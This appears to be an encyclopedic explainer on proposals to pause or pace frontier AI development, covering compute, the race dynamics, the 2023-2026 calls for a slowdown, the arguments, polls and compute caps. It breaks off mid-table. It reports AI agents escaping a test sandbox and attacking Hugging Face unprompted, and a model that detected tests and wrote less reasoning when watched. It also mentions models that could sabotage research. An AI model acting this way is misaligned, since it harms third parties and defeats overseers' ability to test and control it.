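# Pauses, industry standards and government rules: proposals for coordinating frontier AI development

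## What frontier AI training is and who could agree to slow it

Frontier models are AI models at or near the highest general capability reached so far. A handful of companies build them, most of them American and the rest Chinese, and now use their own models for part of the research that leads to the next ones. Since 2023, scientists, public figures, employees of these companies and, lately, their chief executives have called for ways to slow this work so that safety research, security and law can keep up. Some want a pause, which would halt the training or improvement of frontier models for a fixed time or until stated conditions hold. Others want pacing, which would deliberately slow progress without halting it. As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor China has written either proposal into law.

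### How companies build a frontier model

A large AI model is a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the developer's computers process a very large body of text and other data. At each point the model predicts the next fragment of text (a "token"), and the software measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of repetitions, the model has its general abilities. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), pretraining is the most expensive and time-consuming stage.

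In post-training, which follows pretraining, developers show the model examples of good answers, or let it attempt tasks, score the attempts and adjust the weights towards whatever scored well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 30 writers, found that improvements increasingly come from post-training and from letting models use more computing power while they work out an answer. A limit on pretraining alone would therefore miss a growing share of progress.

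Next the company tests the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a weapon. Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule this out. The same survey found that reliable testing has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use. A company can also use a model internally, for coding and experiments, well before releasing it to the public. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models that then help build the next, would happen during this internal use. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to train its successors.

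All of these stages consume compute, the processing power that training or running a model takes. Engineers count it in operations (FLOP) or in chip-hours. By a standard rule of thumb, training costs about six operations per parameter for every token of data, and inference, which means running the finished model to answer requests, costs about two. Take an invented model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data:

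- Training: 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.
- One answer of 1,000 tokens: 2 × 10¹² × 10³ = 2 × 10¹⁵ operations.

The training run takes as much computation as 60 billion such answers. A real example is GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train it. That comes to at least 290 to 430 million chip-hours. This is an outsider's estimate, but only the order of magnitude matters here.

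Training also differs from serving users in how closely the chips must be connected. During training, the chips repeatedly combine their corrections to the weights, so they need very fast links to one another, and developers put them in one enormous data centre or a few closely connected ones. Each user's request needs only a small group of chips and is independent of the others, so a company can spread requests over many sites, even though together they use a great deal of compute.

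Most schemes for limiting AI rely on the fact that large-scale training takes more chips than inference, or running an existing model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines several arrangements, including one in which inspectors could allow known chips to run existing models but forbid large-scale training on them. The same paper notes that if the aim is to stop people from using existing models for forbidden research, inspectors must watch virtually all the relevant clusters, because inference takes relatively few chips.

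### Whose consent matters

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, formerly xAI) as the four biggest AI companies. Meta and Microsoft also develop advanced models. Amodei says the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so if one refused to slow down, it could undo a slowdown by the rest.

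Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are the next group. Fithian claimed in the same interview, without giving figures, that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. If he is right, China would struggle to overtake a rival quickly through computing power alone, but it would still catch up with one that paused for long enough. Amodei accepts this limit and argues that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows.

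Nvidia designs most of the chips used for frontier training. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and a single German company, Zeiss, makes the precision mirrors inside those machines. China can build the second-best type of lithography machine, Fithian said, but still needs components from abroad. A few governments could therefore cut off the supply of new chips, though this would not affect the chips already in data centres. The industry is not asking for restraint. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Congress that America "must win the global AI competition", according to the Los Angeles Times' *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink* (2026).

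The US government has the most direct power of any government because it can regulate the leading companies and control exports of their chips. The White House does not want to lose its edge over China, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), but Democratic victories in the November midterm elections have made safety legislation more likely. China's government has the corresponding power over Chinese developers, and no global limit could last without its participation. The European Union can set conditions for any company that sells AI models in its market, and ASML and Zeiss are both based there, but it has no authority to stop a training run in the United States.

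### Three families of proposal

The proposals fall into three families, which differ in who makes the decision and what holds people to it.

| Family | Who decides | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause or pacing agreement | Companies or states, jointly | Those who join | The others may resume at full speed; a treaty can add sanctions |
| Industry self-regulation | Each company, or an industry group | Companies that volunteer | Bad publicity, lost staff or customers; the company may rewrite its own policy |
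| Government rules | A legislature or regulator | Every company within its jurisdiction, willing or not | Fines, court orders, a blocked release or training run |

Joint pledges by companies could fit in either of the first two rows, depending on whether the promise is conditional on what others do. A safety framework, a company's policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards, commits the company whatever its rivals do. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. If a company instead promises to slow down if its rivals do too, it is offering an agreement. Such offers between competitors can raise antitrust problems, and NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reported that Amodei wants limited exemptions for safety cooperation.

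The accord that the companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 is self-regulation, although the setting may suggest otherwise. The companies voluntarily promised to "self-police", according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report.

### Why a company that wants to slow down may keep racing

Suppose two companies, A and B, can each slow down or race. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the value of the outcome to A and the second is its value to B. The numbers are invented, and only their order and rough spacing matter.

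| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both companies prefer the top left cell, where both slow down, because the work becomes safer and neither loses ground. But if B races, A gets 2 by racing and only 1 by slowing, so A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks B will slow with probability *p*, slowing is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* to A, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Slowing is the better choice only if *p* is above one half. If slowing while B races would be a disaster for A, worth −3 instead of 1, *p* must be above five-sixths. Two companies that both want to slow down may therefore race because each doubts that the other will slow.

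Game theorists call this an assurance game, and the companies describe their situation in much the same way. OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that they increasingly make safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. They added that OpenAI's September pause in training its most capable models came "at a real competitive cost".

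Suppose instead that each company would most like to race while its rival slows, so that the 4 and the 3 trade places in the table. Racing is then worth 2 + 2*p* and slowing 1 + 2*p*, so racing wins by one point whatever B does. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Better information about B would not lead A to slow; only a penalty on racing of more than one point would. The choice between the families of proposals therefore depends partly on which table matches the companies' actual preferences. Outside evaluators who can confirm that everyone has slowed might be enough in the assurance game, but the prisoner's dilemma calls for a law or a treaty with sanctions.

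The public evidence is not enough to tell which table applies. Executives have obvious reasons to claim that they would gladly slow if others did. OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's decision in November to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks did involve some sacrifice, but a company might make the same sacrifice for its reputation. The same structure applies between states. Fithian and his co-author Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher, study a ten-year pause in which the United States and China each want to stop only if they can verify that the other has stopped.

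### The calls for a slowdown, 2023 to 2026

The first prominent call for a pause came in March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. Its open letter urged all AI companies to halt, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, signed it, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the organisers explained that they did not want to stop all AI research or the use of existing products. They suggested a training run's compute as a workable measure of a model's power. They also believed that the companies would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to keep going, which again fits the assurance game.

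No pause followed (MIT Technology Review, *Six months on from the pause letter*, 2023). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) later argued that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones available then. The letter's organisers had wanted the time mainly for coordination, and conceded that the governance measures they sought would take longer than six months.

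The institute's second initiative, a statement released on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025), had no fixed term. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, until there was strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that the work would be safe and controllable. The signatories ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to the political strategist Steve Bannon. Stuart Russell, another prominent AI researcher who signed, said the statement was not a ban in the usual sense and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). Nobody can say in advance how long these conditions would take to meet, so the delay could be of any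 length.

In July 2026, during an OpenAI security test, AI agents escaped their isolated environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Cameron, 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*). Nobody had asked them to do this. The damage was small, but Amodei named the incident as one of two reasons he changed his mind about slowing down. The other was the speed at which AI had begun to help build AI.

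Later that month employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which has 1,386 signatories, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Because of the prospect of automated AI research, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the option of slowing, but did not ask for a pause or say when anyone should use the tools. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) overstated this as a demand to slow down. Some signatories went further in personal comments, such as Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that the world must coordinate to slow the race. Ilya Sutskever, chief executive of the AI company Safe Superintelligence, warned that a badly implemented scheme could make things worse.

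The chief executives followed on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published an essay with a three-step plan that began with outside evaluators inside companies and ended with global coordination. He stressed that pacing did not mean halting training. Within nine hours, Musk wrote "Dario is right", Altman agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction but said the details needed work. They agreed more on a direction than on a plan. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their appeal was a bid for rules that would favour them over smaller rivals. Berkowitz saw no comparable moment in China.

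On 30 November the executives made more specific demands. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined federal legislation that would include speed limits on AI-driven AI development. He also wanted the government to be able to block training or releases, but he still called stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable". Altman and Brockman proposed limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities and requiring companies to prove their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. Hassabis backed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

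The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a full pause, replied the next day. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) argued on the group's behalf that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. The group proposed pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, using the pause to show Beijing that Washington was serious, and then trying to negotiate an international deal. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the group would support resuming development as slowly as possible without losing.

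## Whether to slow down at all: the arguments

People who want slower AI development disagree about policy, but most of them rely on the same argument:

1. AI capability is growing faster than anyone's ability to test and control it.
2. Some of the failures that could result cannot be undone.
3. Extra time would let researchers, companies and governments make those failures less likely.
4. So companies should build more capable models more slowly than they otherwise would.

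The conclusion depends on all three premises. If testing kept up, or if people could always repair the damage, companies could fix problems as they appeared. If extra time did not improve safety, slowing down would only postpone the danger.

### Is capability outrunning control?

AI capability is growing fast. According to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the pace has quickened since 2024. Amodei says progress accelerated again in the summer of 2026, mainly because of AI's growing role in AI research. That is a company head's own account, but Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Logan Kilpatrick of Google, a rival company, on "early signs of recursive self-improvement" there.

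Testing has become harder. Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes outside researchers' tests of GPT-6 Astra. About half the time, the model detected that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in the tests was weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. The researchers also read its chain of thought, the written log of its reasoning, but the model wrote much less in the log when they told it that someone was reading. Rodriguez says the researchers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

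OpenAI had less reason for confidence in Astra than a list of passed tests would suggest, though none of this proves that Astra is dangerous. It is harder to say how fast the gap is widening, because there is no measure of control comparable to task length. Even the blogger thezvi, who thinks the companies' precautions are woefully inadequate, grants in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. The premise is therefore better supported as a claim about the direction of AI development than about current products.

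Law moves more slowly than AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He writes that in four years, models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

### Failures that cannot be undone

The Hugging Face attack did little damage. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could hijack computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. People could recover even from that. The escape or theft of a dangerous model is more clearly irreversible, because the developer cannot recall weights that have been copied to computers it does not control. The most extreme case is a permanent loss of human control over AI,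 which has no precedent to study.

Aditya Sinha, a public policy professional writing in The New Indian Express, traces this part of the argument to the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held in 1979 that the bad forecast should take precedence when the stakes are irreversible. Sinha also sees a weakness in the argument, which he connects with Blaise Pascal's wager, because a large enough loss justifies any pause and the people who want the pause are the ones who assert how large the loss would be.

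Suppose, for illustration, that slowing down for a year means losing one year of AI's benefits, and that a catastrophe would mean losing the equivalent of *L* years of them. If slowing lowers the probability of catastrophe by *d*, it is worthwhile when *d* × *L* is greater than 1. If *L* is 100, slowing must reduce the risk by more than one percentage point. If *L* is 10,000, it need only reduce the risk by more than a hundredth of a percentage point, an effect so small that hardly anyone could measure it or rule it out. But if extra time does nothing for safety, *d* is zero and no loss is large enough to justify the delay, so the argument depends heavily on the third premise.

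### What to do with the extra time

Amodei says that the question for any slowdown was always "what would you do with the extra time?" He writes that studying the dangers of advanced AI in the models of 2023 would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study this behaviour and test remedies. He believes that if companies spent an extra year or two on alignment (making models reliably act as intended) before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk. The public would also have more time to decide how it wants AI used.

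The AI Futures Project thinks this is far too optimistic. Lifland writes that the group does not believe researchers are just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even allowing for the companies' "nebulous" plans to speed up safety research with AI. Thezvi complains that Amodei asserts without argument that the right choices can make the risks very small.

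The two sides disagree about what kind of problem alignment is. If the dangers are mostly faults that show up in current models and that careful engineers can fix, another year would help a lot. But if superintelligent models will fail in ways that do not show up in weaker ones, a year of studying weaker models will leave much of the risk in place. No one has measured how much risk a month of delay removes, and the record of the past few years fits either view. Lifland's doubts are a reason to expect less from a short slowdown and to start negotiating a longer one, but not a reason to refuse the short one.

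### The cost of waiting

Delay could also harm people, because some would die of diseases that faster AI development might have cured in time. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The AI Policy Institute lists other benefits that opponents of regulation do not want to lose, including wider access to legal and medical expertise and the ability of small businesses to operate on a scale once reserved for large firms.

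Rodriguez replies that a slowdown would apply to building more powerful models, and that people could go on using the ones that already exist. She thinks these could still transform medicine and science, because businesses and researchers have barely begun to use them. This is a good answer for legal advice or small-business software, but a weaker one for any cure that only a more capable model would find. Slowing may also delay some protection, since Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Delaying such cures and defences by six weeks would do little harm, but delaying them by the many years that the AI Futures Project has in mind could do a great deal.

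### Doubt that the danger is near

President Trump rejects the claim that AI is dangerous. According to Sinha, he called fear of AI a "hoax" within days of Amodei's September essay, and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) records his statement that the United States "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world". He opposes slowing down partly because he believes China would gain the advantage, an objection that would stand even if the danger were real.

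According to Sinha, the former Trump official David Sacks makes the narrower argument that legal liability already gives companies a reason to prevent their models from misbehaving. Two chief executives added that customers will abandon agents that misbehave. Sinha answers that the agents in July attacked a third party, not OpenAI's customers, so customers had no particular reason to leave. Liability does cover third parties, but it applies after the damage is done, and a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than everything it owns.

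A sceptic can accept all this and still think superintelligence is too far off to justify limits today. Amodei himself says AI cannot yet build its own successor without human involvement, though he thinks it may be able to in the near future. One of his co-founders thinks this could happen as early as 2027, according to Rodriguez. Nobody can settle this by argument, but a policy can allow for either answer. If a rule applies only when a model shows a dangerous capability, and the sceptics are right, it will rarely apply and will place little burden on companies beyond the testing. A fixed ceiling on compute would slow companies whether or not the danger was near. The sceptics therefore have a better case against fixed ceilings than against conditional rules, although conditional rules depend on tests, and models have begun to recognise when they are being tested.

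### The overhang: why a pause may end in a jump

During a pause on training, manufacturers keep delivering chips and researchers keep finding methods that get more out of each one. When the pause ends, companies can use the accumulated chips and methods in a single, much larger training run. Researchers call this unused potential an overhang.

Suppose, using invented rates, that each year a company's stock of chips doubles and better methods triple what each chip achieves. Effective compute (the number of chips multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) then grows sixfold a year. If the company normally trains a new model every quarter, each uses about 1.6 times as much effective compute as the one before. The table compares three versions of a one-year pause.

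| What the pause stops | Effective compute when it ends (start = 1) | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | 2 × 3 = 6 | None |
| Training runs and research on methods | 2 | About 7 months |
| Training runs, research and new chips | 1 | 12 months |

In the top row, the company ends the year where it would have been anyway, but gets there in one sixfold jump, skipping three intermediate models that would have given researchers and everyone else some warning. In the middle row, the company restarts at a level it would otherwise have reached after four and a half months, so it stays about seven months behind.

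The problem is smaller than the top row suggests. Researchers test new methods by training models, so a halt to training would slow their work, and companies that could not train would probably buy fewer chips. But the problem is still large enough to matter. Lifland's group estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining, while research continues, puts off dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

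Supporters of a pause can answer that this is an argument against narrow pauses, not against pausing in general. The AI Futures Project wants to stop AI research and development, not just large training runs, which would move the case from the top row towards the middle one. Governments could also end a pause gradually, by raising a ceiling on training in steps, so that companies would still have to build the intermediate models. And the year is still useful to safety researchers, even if they have only older models to study. In the bottom row, there is no overhang, but ordinary users of existing models are left short of chips.

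### The critical window and the case for adjustable limits

Amodei's claim that a pause made little sense in 2023 rests on a more general idea that some writers call the critical window, the range of capability in which extra time does the most good. Models below this range are too weak to reveal the problems that matter or to help much in solving them. Within it, researchers can study dangerous behaviour while mistakes are still survivable, but above it a single failure may be beyond repair.

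Suppose that voters and companies will tolerate a total of 12 months of delay, and that models would pass through the window in six months at full speed. If governments use the delay before the window opens, researchers still get only six months inside it. If governments save the delay for the window, researchers get 18 months, because progress runs at a third of its normal speed. Slower progress also lets them study a series of slightly stronger models, whereas a complete stop would leave them with the same model for a year and possibly a jump in capability at the end.

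For this reason several writers prefer limits that an authority can tighten or loosen as evidence comes in. Amodei proposes a waiting period before a new model may help build its successors, which a qualified agency could extend. Safety checkpoints adjust the delay automatically, so a company that can immediately show its model is safe loses almost no time, while one that needs several years to fix a fault waits that long. Rodriguez likes this logic but notes that a checkpoint usually takes effect when the dangerous model already exists and someone could steal it.

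Nobody can see where the window begins or ends. If AI takes over AI research, models might cross it well before a regulator could notice and respond. Acting too early uses up some of the public's patience, but acting too late could be far worse. People who think the window is open now, or that safety needs many years of work, have little reason to save their 12 months for later. This is roughly the AI Futures Project's position. Adjustable limits also have a political weakness, because companies will lobby any agency that can loosen them.

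### Who would gain power from a slowdown

Many founders, investors and conservative commentators worry less about the speed of AI than about who would control it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, said Amodei's plan had a single point of failure, the regulator. He complained that Amodei devotes pages to controlling AI but none to restraining the officials who could switch it off. According to Freedom Bunker, he called the plan "Skynet with a press office", after the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. Le Pogam also thinks that regulating frontier companies, which can afford many lawyers, would let them write the rules and shut out everyone else.

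A conservative commentator focuses on Anthropic's money in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). He writes that the company had just gone public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and that the outside auditors Amodei wants would come from a safety movement that Anthropic and its associates fund and dominate. Sacks has similarly said that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shares investors and staff with Anthropic. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals got a cold reception outside Anthropic.

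Economists call this problem regulatory capture. George Stigler argued about 50 years ago that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. Sinha applies this to AI, arguing that if every model with a certain capability needs a certificate, the companies that already hold certificates keep their market positions. He reports that the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI called Trump in August to stop a proposed industry regulator, saying it would entrench the three leading companies.

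The theory fits some proposals better than others. Paperwork and audits cost a large company about as much as a small one, so they favour large companies. A speed limit at the frontier mainly hurts the leader, because its rivals can keep catching up until they reach the limit too. An incumbent that wanted only to protect its lead would do better to ask for expensive paperwork without a speed limit, but Amodei has asked for both paperwork and a speed limit. Sinha adds that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, and a company does not usually capture a government that is punishing it.

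Le Pogam's worry about officials is harder to dismiss. As Hot Air acknowledges in its summary, the plan would require any decision to block a model to go through a defined administrative process, but a process can follow its own rules and still be slow or partisan. Lifland accepts that such a power would bring "many huge problems" but supports it because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risk against their own gain. Good design can reduce the danger of capture. Bank examiners, for instance, work for the supervisor, not the bank, whereas the evaluators in Amodei's voluntary scheme enter at the company's invitation and under a contract with it. Anthropic's motives do not determine whether slowing down would make AI safer.

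### What polls and surveys show

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast. In a September poll by AP-NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held this view (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) gives the full breakdown. A majority supported a temporary pause in Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), and most respondents in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) wanted more regulation. The table shortens the questions.

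| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times (AP-NORC) | 2,140 adults, September 2026 | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |
| Verasight | 1,509 adults, July–August 2025 | Some experts propose a temporary pause on AI that outperforms humans at most tasks, until regulation is stronger. Support or oppose? | 67% support, 16% oppose, 17% unsure |
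| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, June 2026 | Ban AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe, or have no regulation? | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute | Same | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards? | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,330 people, February–March 2026 | Has the government done too little, too much or the right amount to regulate AI? | 65% too little, 26% right amount, 8% too much |
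| Pew Research Center | 3,488 adults, June 2026 | How important is it that the US leads the world in developing AI? | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |

Support for a ban in the AI Policy Institute's poll depended heavily on the alternative offered. The ban won easily against no regulation but lost by 45 points against standards. The exact percentages deserve some caution because the group campaigns on AI policy and recruited its respondents from opt-in web panels, but this does not explain such a large swing between two questions in the same poll. Quoting only one of the results can make the public look eager for a ban or opposed to one.

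When poll questions offer no alternative, people can support more than one policy. In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 64% of adults favoured an immediate pause until advanced AI was proven safe, and 73% favoured slow, heavily regulated development. If the same people answered both questions, at least 37% supported both policies. A Fox News poll of registered voters in December 2025 did offer an alternative, but its question combined rapid development with a reason for it. Eight in ten chose a careful approach that would manage risks over rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, according to *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025). But in September 2026 most respondents to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China, even though they preferred slowing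 AI to stopping it.

"Too fast" can also mean different things. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll of 2,545 adults in which 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. A limit on training would do little for someone who fears that existing models will take their job. None of the questions in the table covers how long people would wait for new medicines or how much growth they would give up. Respondents may also misjudge the facts. In the Pew survey, 36% thought China was ahead in AI and only 12% thought the United States was, but Amodei puts American frontier models several months ahead.

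Expert opinion also has limits. Sinha cites a preprint from the university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that uses a 15% probability of catastrophe, the median answer in a survey. That figure reflects what respondents believe, since there are no past catastrophes of this kind from which to calculate a rate. It is also not evidence of whether slowing down would lower the probability. Nobody counted the colleagues who read the employees' July letter and declined to sign it.

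## What a limit could apply to, and how much delay each limit buys

To make a more capable model, a company needs compute, researchers and, increasingly, help from its existing models. A limit can apply to the training run, to the compute spent on research, to the models that help with the research, to the capability of the new model, or to its assessed risk. Limits on inputs are easier for inspectors to check, but limits on capability and risk are closer to what people fear. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that a rule that only makes companies hold finished models back from the public does not slow the growth of capability inside the company.

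### The start of a large training run

The simplest limit bars a company from starting a training run above a certain size or before a certain date. Anthropic set a voluntary limit of this kind when it decided to move its next pretraining run from November to January. In the meantime, the company can still run experiments, post-train its existing models and serve customers.

Regulators usually set a size limit by the number of operations used in training. A frontier run costs millions of dollars and needs specialised hardware, so a high threshold doesn't affect universities and small companies. But the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cautions that training compute is an imprecise guide to how harmful a model may be, and that better algorithms can greatly reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If better methods triple what each operation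 achieves every year, then two years from now a run at a fixed ceiling of 10²⁶ operations will achieve as much as one of 9 × 10²⁶ would today. The institute therefore recommends using a threshold to trigger closer scrutiny.

A company can also stay under the limit on single runs by improving its models through post-training or longer reasoning, or by dividing one long run into stages and reporting each as a separate run. A regulator could add the stages together, but it would then be close to counting all research compute. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* therefore makes a hard cap on a company's total research compute the main restriction, with a progressive tax below the cap, and uses the limit on single runs as a backstop against evasion.

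### The share of compute spent on capability research

A research compute cap limits the share of a company's compute that may go to making models more capable, but leaves the company free to choose its projects. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, describes one version. Its cap covers experiments on algorithms, the production and filtering of training data, training itself, and any internal use of models for these purposes. Work that helps both safety and capability also counts towards the cap. The paper's example company moves its compute as follows.

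| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research that makes models more capable | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Programs that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The percentages are illustrative and add up to slightly less than 100. If the company has a million chips, capability research falls from 640,000 chips to 190,000. Of the roughly 450,000 chips this frees, about 320,000 go to serving customers, and the rest go about equally to misuse monitoring and other research. The company can now serve 2.7 times as many requests, so it has more to sell while it slows down, although it may have to lower its prices to sell it all.

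A fixed percentage becomes less restrictive as the company buys chips. If its stock doubles every six months, 19% of the stock after ten and a half months will be as many chips as 64% was at the start. A regulator who wants a longer delay has to lower the percentage or cap the absolute amount. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), written for the same group, suggests an absolute cap of zero, or of 10% of a company's compute spending at the end of 2026.

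The obvious way to cheat is to label capability research as safety research. Larsen and Dean concede that they have no crisp definition of either and that there are many edge cases. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed a way to avoid most disputes over which is which. Under its plan, a company must use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, which leaves at most 5% for private capability research. If the company used the 25% for capability research, it would pay the whole cost and have to publish the results, so its competitors would get them free.

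Publication could also make safety experiments less informative about the newest models, because researchers may leave out the company's newest code to avoid leaking it. The group would therefore start with a published share of about 5%, exempt code that reveals a model's design, and raise the share once the arrangement works.

A company could also use some of the 70% for customers to help its own training. It could ask a friendly outside firm to generate training data with its model and then buy the data back, or train on its customers' conversations. The August plan forbids both. Larsen and Dean would instead have companies report the customer requests that feed into training. In their example, these requests use 2% of the compute. Both plans depend on auditors who can check the company's records.

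If the customer share rises to 100%, the rule becomes a pause, and nobody can train a frontier model. Companies could prepare by producing training data before the pause starts, and human engineers could still find ways to run models more efficiently during it.

### The models that do the research

A waiting period limits the tools a company's researchers can use. The company may train a new model and sell it at once, but for a set time it may not use that model to make later models more capable. During that time, its researchers work with older models.

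The proposed delays differ mainly in length. Amodei would start with a legally required delay of 60 to 90 days for any model with significantly greater capabilities. Anthropic is trying 14 days, which Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports will apply to each model that advances the frontier. In August, the AI Futures Project suggested about nine months. Westover would accept six months, or a ban on using any model made after January 2026 for AI research.

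A limit could slow an acceleration that has already begun. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports a November finding by METR that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help.

A waiting period before a company can use a new model for research slows the company more when models are improving faster. With a nine-month wait, the company loses 10% of its research speed if today's best model doubles that speed and the best model of nine months ago multiplied it by 1.8. It loses 80% if today's model multiplies speed by ten and the old one only by two. The rule would therefore cause little delay if the sceptics are right about self-improvement. The AI Futures Project adds two other advantages. The public would see a new model before the company used it for research, and models would take longer to reach the point where they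 could sabotage research or train their successors to serve the models' own goals.

Companies could exploit the exemptions. Anthropic's trial exempts alignment, security and safety work, and the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company itself decides which work qualifies. A new model that writes better monitoring software for a training cluster may also make the cluster more efficient. Companies could also replace each big release with several small upgrades, none of which is "significantly" more capable than the last. To tell whether a model is helping with forbidden research, an inspector needs to see what it is doing as well as when it was completed.

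Regulators could set the limit by capability instead of age. For example, they could bar companies from using a model for AI research if it scores above a certain level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. But companies would then have an incentive to lower their models' scores, and a score is easier to dispute than the date a model finished training.

### How much delay to expect

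The AI Futures Project has published estimates for all three kinds of input limit. The first row below is by Larsen and Dean, and the others are by Lifland.

| Limit | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 15% research compute cap from January 2027 | About a year until the intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI-driven progress |
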